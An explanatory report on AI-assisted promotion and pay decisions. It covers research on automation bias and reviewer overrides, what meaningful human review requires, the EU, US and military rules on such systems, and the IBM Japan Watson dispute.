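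The experiment's design made it easy for participants to defer to the AI. When candidates are about equally good, following the AI doesn't lead to a worse choice, and the participants would never have to work with the people they chose. A colonel choosing between two majors with very different records would have more reason to disagree with the software. But promotion decisions near a cutoff are often between similar candidates, and the experiment is good evidence about those decisions.

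Experience may not keep reviewers from deferring to AI. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI could still default to accepting its feedback when its recommendations were inconsistent. Deference can also fade, as in a 2018 study by Stevenson which, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier practice.

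People seem to do better when they search for candidates themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the database by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and lists tended to be fairer when humans deliberated more.

### When an override helps

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Wilson and colleagues found over-reliance on a simulated AI whose racial preferences contained no information about which candidates were better. Hoffman and colleagues found signs of under-reliance on a hiring test that did contain information about who would stay in the job. The findings are compatible because the advice was so different. In both cases, people had trouble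 judging how informative the advice was.

Which of the model's picks a reviewer overrides matters more than how many, as an invented example shows. A reviewer has to pick the better officer in each of 100 pairs. The model picks correctly 70% of the time. In 20 of the pairs, the reviewer has worked with the officers and picks correctly 90% of the time. In the other 80, the reviewer has only the file and picks correctly 55% of the time. The reviewer's errors are independent of the model's.

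| Reviewer's habit | Overrides per 100 pairs | Correct choices per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the model's choice | 0 | 70 |
| Overrides only when they know the officers | 7 | 74 |
| Overrides at every disagreement | 45 | 62 |

About 79% of overrides are correct when the reviewer knows the officers, compared with 34% when the reviewer has only the file. Someone who overrides at every disagreement therefore does worse than someone who never overrides, even though some of those overrides are excellent. The recruiters who made the most exceptions may have been in this position.

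Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could limit how many exceptions each manager makes. A limit of seven would suit the reviewer in the example if they used all seven on officers they knew well and not on friends. A fixed limit would be a mistake where the model has a known weakness. If AutoCSL again scored military intelligence officers badly, the limit would stop reviewers from correcting most of the errors.

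### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who reads only the file the model has already scored mostly adds noise. To add useful information, they need evidence the model lacked, such as an interview, feedback from subordinates or their own experience working with the candidate.

Human reviewers also need enough time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, both on their own and with an AI's estimate in view. When the AI's estimate was 20 points higher, the pathologists' final estimate was about 8 points higher without time pressure and nearly 10 points higher with it. The AI's estimate swayed them whether it would have improved their own estimate or made it worse. The effect of time pressure was modest, but a promotion board may have thousands of files to read.

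Reviewers may be more likely to keep their own judgment if they form it before seeing the AI's score. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a person's first answer to a reasoning problem differed from the AI's. More confident people were less likely to switch. The study had only 27 participants and the analysis was exploratory. A confident first answer may also be wrong.

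The stronger reason for a first judgment is that it leaves a record. The AI still influenced the pathologists' final estimates, but their independent estimates let the researchers measure how much. An institution that stores both judgments can later check which predicted performance better. The record would also help explain a fall in exceptions like Wonder's.

Members of Air Force boards already score every file without conferring, and the board then discusses files on which the scores differ widely, according to Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management*. If boards used a model, members could see its score at the discussion stage, after giving their own.

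Finally, reviewers need the authority to change the result without putting themselves at a disadvantage. If they have to justify every override but never an acceptance, accepting is easier. An institution can reduce this imbalance by asking for written reasons in a random sample of both.

None of these conditions helps candidates whom the software removes before the review starts. A reviewer who sees only a shortlist can't restore a candidate they don't already know of. The Army's leaders added some officers to AutoCSL's invitations, but those were officers someone had thought to look for.

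Reviewers could find other strong candidates by reading a random sample of the removed files. Suppose that software removes 1,500 files and 30 of them belong to strong candidates. A reviewer who reads 150 of the removed files, chosen at random, has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 30. The sample would contain about three of them on average, which is enough to show that something is wrong, but the reviewer would miss the other 27 or so.

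### European rules

The European Union's AI Act classes AI used for promotion decisions, or to monitor and evaluate employees' performance, as high-risk. Developers of these systems will have to check their training data for bias, state how accurate the system is, and design it so that a person can oversee it. That person must be able to ignore or reverse its output, and must be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Employers will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell workers and their representatives before using the system.

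These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July moved the date for AI used in employment to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the new date. A private employer's system in use by then will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly, which may lead to disputes over models that developers retrain every year. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes.

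The oversight duty may be hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving a reviewer relied too much on a system requires knowing what the right decision would have been. It considers expert testimony the only workable form of proof for now. Promotion is a particularly difficult case because nobody can observe merit on the day of the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but they can then ask for human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision.

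European data protection authorities still treat a decision as "solely" automated if the only human involvement is a token signature. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about Schufa, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a promotion score that managers almost always follow.

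### City and state rules in the United States

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers tools that screen employees for promotion as well as job applicants. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before using it, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how often it scores them above the median. The law does not require the employer to stop using a tool with poor audit results.

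The law is also easy to avoid. Under the city's rules, it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score the same weight as other factors can skip the audit. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

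Illinois has a broader rule, in force since January 2026. Employers there may not use AI in promotion, hiring, discipline and similar decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and they may not use ZIP codes as a stand-in for such groups. They have to tell employees when they use AI this way, but they don't have to test it.

California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated systems, and require employers to keep the related data for four years. From 1 January 2027, separate rules from the state's privacy regulator will require a company to give notice before it uses software for promotion decisions, and to let employees opt out unless it offers them an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. These privacy rules apply only when the software replaces or substantially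 replaces human judgment, so they do not apply if a reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and can change the decision.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, goes into the most detail on what a reviewer must do. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies when software "materially influences" an important decision, for example by ranking or scoring people, even if a human makes the final choice. An employer must give notice beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the employer has 30 days to describe the software's role and explain the person's rights, which include a "meaningful human review".

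The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, training for the task and enough information to understand the main factors behind the score. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". These requirements are close to what the experiments suggest, but the law does not require the reviewer to make a judgment before seeing the score. An employer must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

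Two exclusions in the law matter for promotion. Employees can have wrong facts about themselves corrected, but not opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations. A worker could therefore fix a missing qualification but not a boss's unfair rating, which may affect the score far more. The law also excludes software that only summarises information for a human and produces no score or other influential inference. A chatbot that turned a manager's blunt praise into a bland sentence might not be covered, even if somebody missed a promotion because of the change.

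The law defines employment in terms of opportunities that create or may create "an employer-employee relationship", which fits hiring better than promotion. But it counts employees as consumers, who have rights under the law. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*, a law firm's guide, advises employers to check the tools they use for promotion and performance management. The Colorado Attorney General published draft rules in August, took comments until 26 October and must adopt final rules before the law takes effect. The draft proposes detailed standards for meaningful review, according to Byte Back (2026).

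The new law replaced a stricter one from 2024 that never took effect. Legislators dropped requirements including impact assessments, risk-management programmes and a duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so employees cannot sue under it, as Argento, Gordon and Wang explain in *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers*.

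### The Uniform Guidelines

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal guidance issued in 1978, cover promotion as well as hiring in the United States and are the source of the four-fifths rule of thumb. If a selection procedure leads to substantially different results for different groups, the employer must carry out a formal validation study to show that the procedure relates to the job, according to Mondaq.

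The Guidelines interpret Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* describes three steps in a claim of "disparate impact", meaning that a practice harms one group more than others, whatever the employer's intent. First, the employee shows that a practice has unequal effects. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the employee can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less unequal effects.

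On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued a legal opinion that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage employers to take race into account. The department argued that the Guidelines' validation requirements go well beyond Title VII and that common selection procedures should be presumed lawful. Former leaders of the federal agencies that enforce employment law object that the opinion relies heavily on a Supreme Court justice's solo concurrence and conflicts with many years of the court's decisions, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

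The federal government has started to act on the opinion. Its personnel office, the OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July. Agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, the National Law Review reported. Those parts would therefore still be in effect in December 2026 even if the commission acted on schedule.

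If the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures were rescinded, employees could still sue for disparate impact under Title VII, because Congress wrote that test into the statute in 1991. But employers would lose the most detailed official account of what a validation study should contain, and they would have less reason to carry one out before they are sued.

### Promotion boards in the armed forces

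American courts have generally held that Title VII does not protect uniformed service members, so military law governs their promotions. Gelder and colleagues note that Defense Department policy has, since 2013, let officer promotion boards consider "automated computer summaries" of information in an officer's official record. Their study describes a fictional board that receives machine-learning metrics, such as a captain's probability of later qualifying for command. They wrote in 2023 that no service used such metrics in promotions.

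It is doubtful that the policy covers a metric of this kind. The statute behind the policy allows a "factual summary" prepared by administrative staff. A list of an officer's postings is plainly a summary of the record, but the term poorly describes a probability of qualifying for command, which is a prediction inferred from what happened to other officers.

The law also controls how information reaches a board. Only the service secretary may address the board in person on matters of substance. Other information has to be in writing, go to every member and enter the board's record. An AI score would therefore be on record, but the law restricts disclosure of the proceedings, so a passed-over officer might never see it.

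The Army wants to go further than summaries and screen out weak records before the board meets. It says it would need new authority from Congress to do this for officers. The account in Task & Purpose names no particular law, but one clear obstacle is that members of an officer promotion board must certify that they carefully considered the record of every officer whose name they received. They could not honestly certify this if software had removed some of the files.

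Sergeants' promotions depend mostly on the Army's own regulations, which is probably why the pilot began with them. AutoCSL avoids the legal problem differently, because an invitation to the command assessment is not a promotion. It can therefore screen an officer out of a career-making command, even though using the same screen at a promotion board would be legally doubtful.

### The IBM Japan dispute

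The best-known labour dispute over AI in pay reviews was about disclosure. In August 2019 IBM Japan told staff it would use its Watson AI to advise managers on pay. A union representing some of its workers asked what data the system used and what managers saw. The company declined to say, and in April 2020 the union filed a complaint with the Tokyo labour relations commission, arguing that IBM Japan had failed to bargain in good faith.

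The union's concerns included privacy, discrimination, the difficulty of understanding the system and the risk that managers would simply follow its recommendations. The last concern was reasonable, since IBM's managers rarely reject algorithmic recommendations on raises.

The two sides settled in August 2024. IBM Japan agreed to give the union a list of all 40 items that the AI considered and to explain how they related to the factors in its pay rules. It also agreed to explain individual assessments that union members questioned. This is more than most of the American laws would give an employee, and the union obtained it through collective bargaining law rather than a rule written for AI. But the settlement took more than four years to reach and does not bind other employers. The list also does not show whether the AI's advice identifies people who do better work.

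### What each rule requires

The table compares the main civilian rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Notice | Tests of group differences | Human review or appeal | Proof that the score predicts performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties start December 2027 | Yes | Developers check data for bias | Human oversight and a right to an explanation | Developers state accuracy, by a measure they choose |
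| GDPR | In force | Yes | No specific test | Yes, for solely automated decisions | No |
| New York City | In force | Yes | Yearly independent audit | No | No |
| Illinois | In force | Yes | None required, but discriminatory effects are illegal | No internal appeal | No |
| California privacy rules | Compliance from January 2027 | Yes | No specific test | Opt-out or human appeal | No |
| Colorado | Starts January 2027 | Yes | No | Yes, where commercially reasonable | No |
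| Uniform Guidelines | Rescission planned | No | Yes | No | Yes, if groups' results differ substantially |

Notice to employees is the most common requirement and the easiest to meet. It has some value by itself. *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* (Jebaratnam, 2026) reviewed nine studies and found that employees judge AI evaluations largely by whether they can understand and question them. But an employee who learns that AI ranked them low still needs evidence to challenge the ranking, and usually only the employer has it.

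Appeals correct individual mistakes, such as a course missing from an employee's record, more easily than a fault that affects everyone's score. Tests of group differences can find such a fault only if it harms one of the groups tested, so a system that rewards visibility could pass New York's audit every year.

Only the Uniform Guidelines require proof that a selection method relates to the job, and the same equal results would exempt the employer from producing it. An employer that had to produce this proof could often use supervisors' ratings as the criterion. The Guidelines warn that such ratings may be biased and ask employers to examine them, but an examination would not easily reveal a preference that most supervisors share. An institution that wants to know whether its ranking tracks merit will therefore have to run tests that no law in the table requires.
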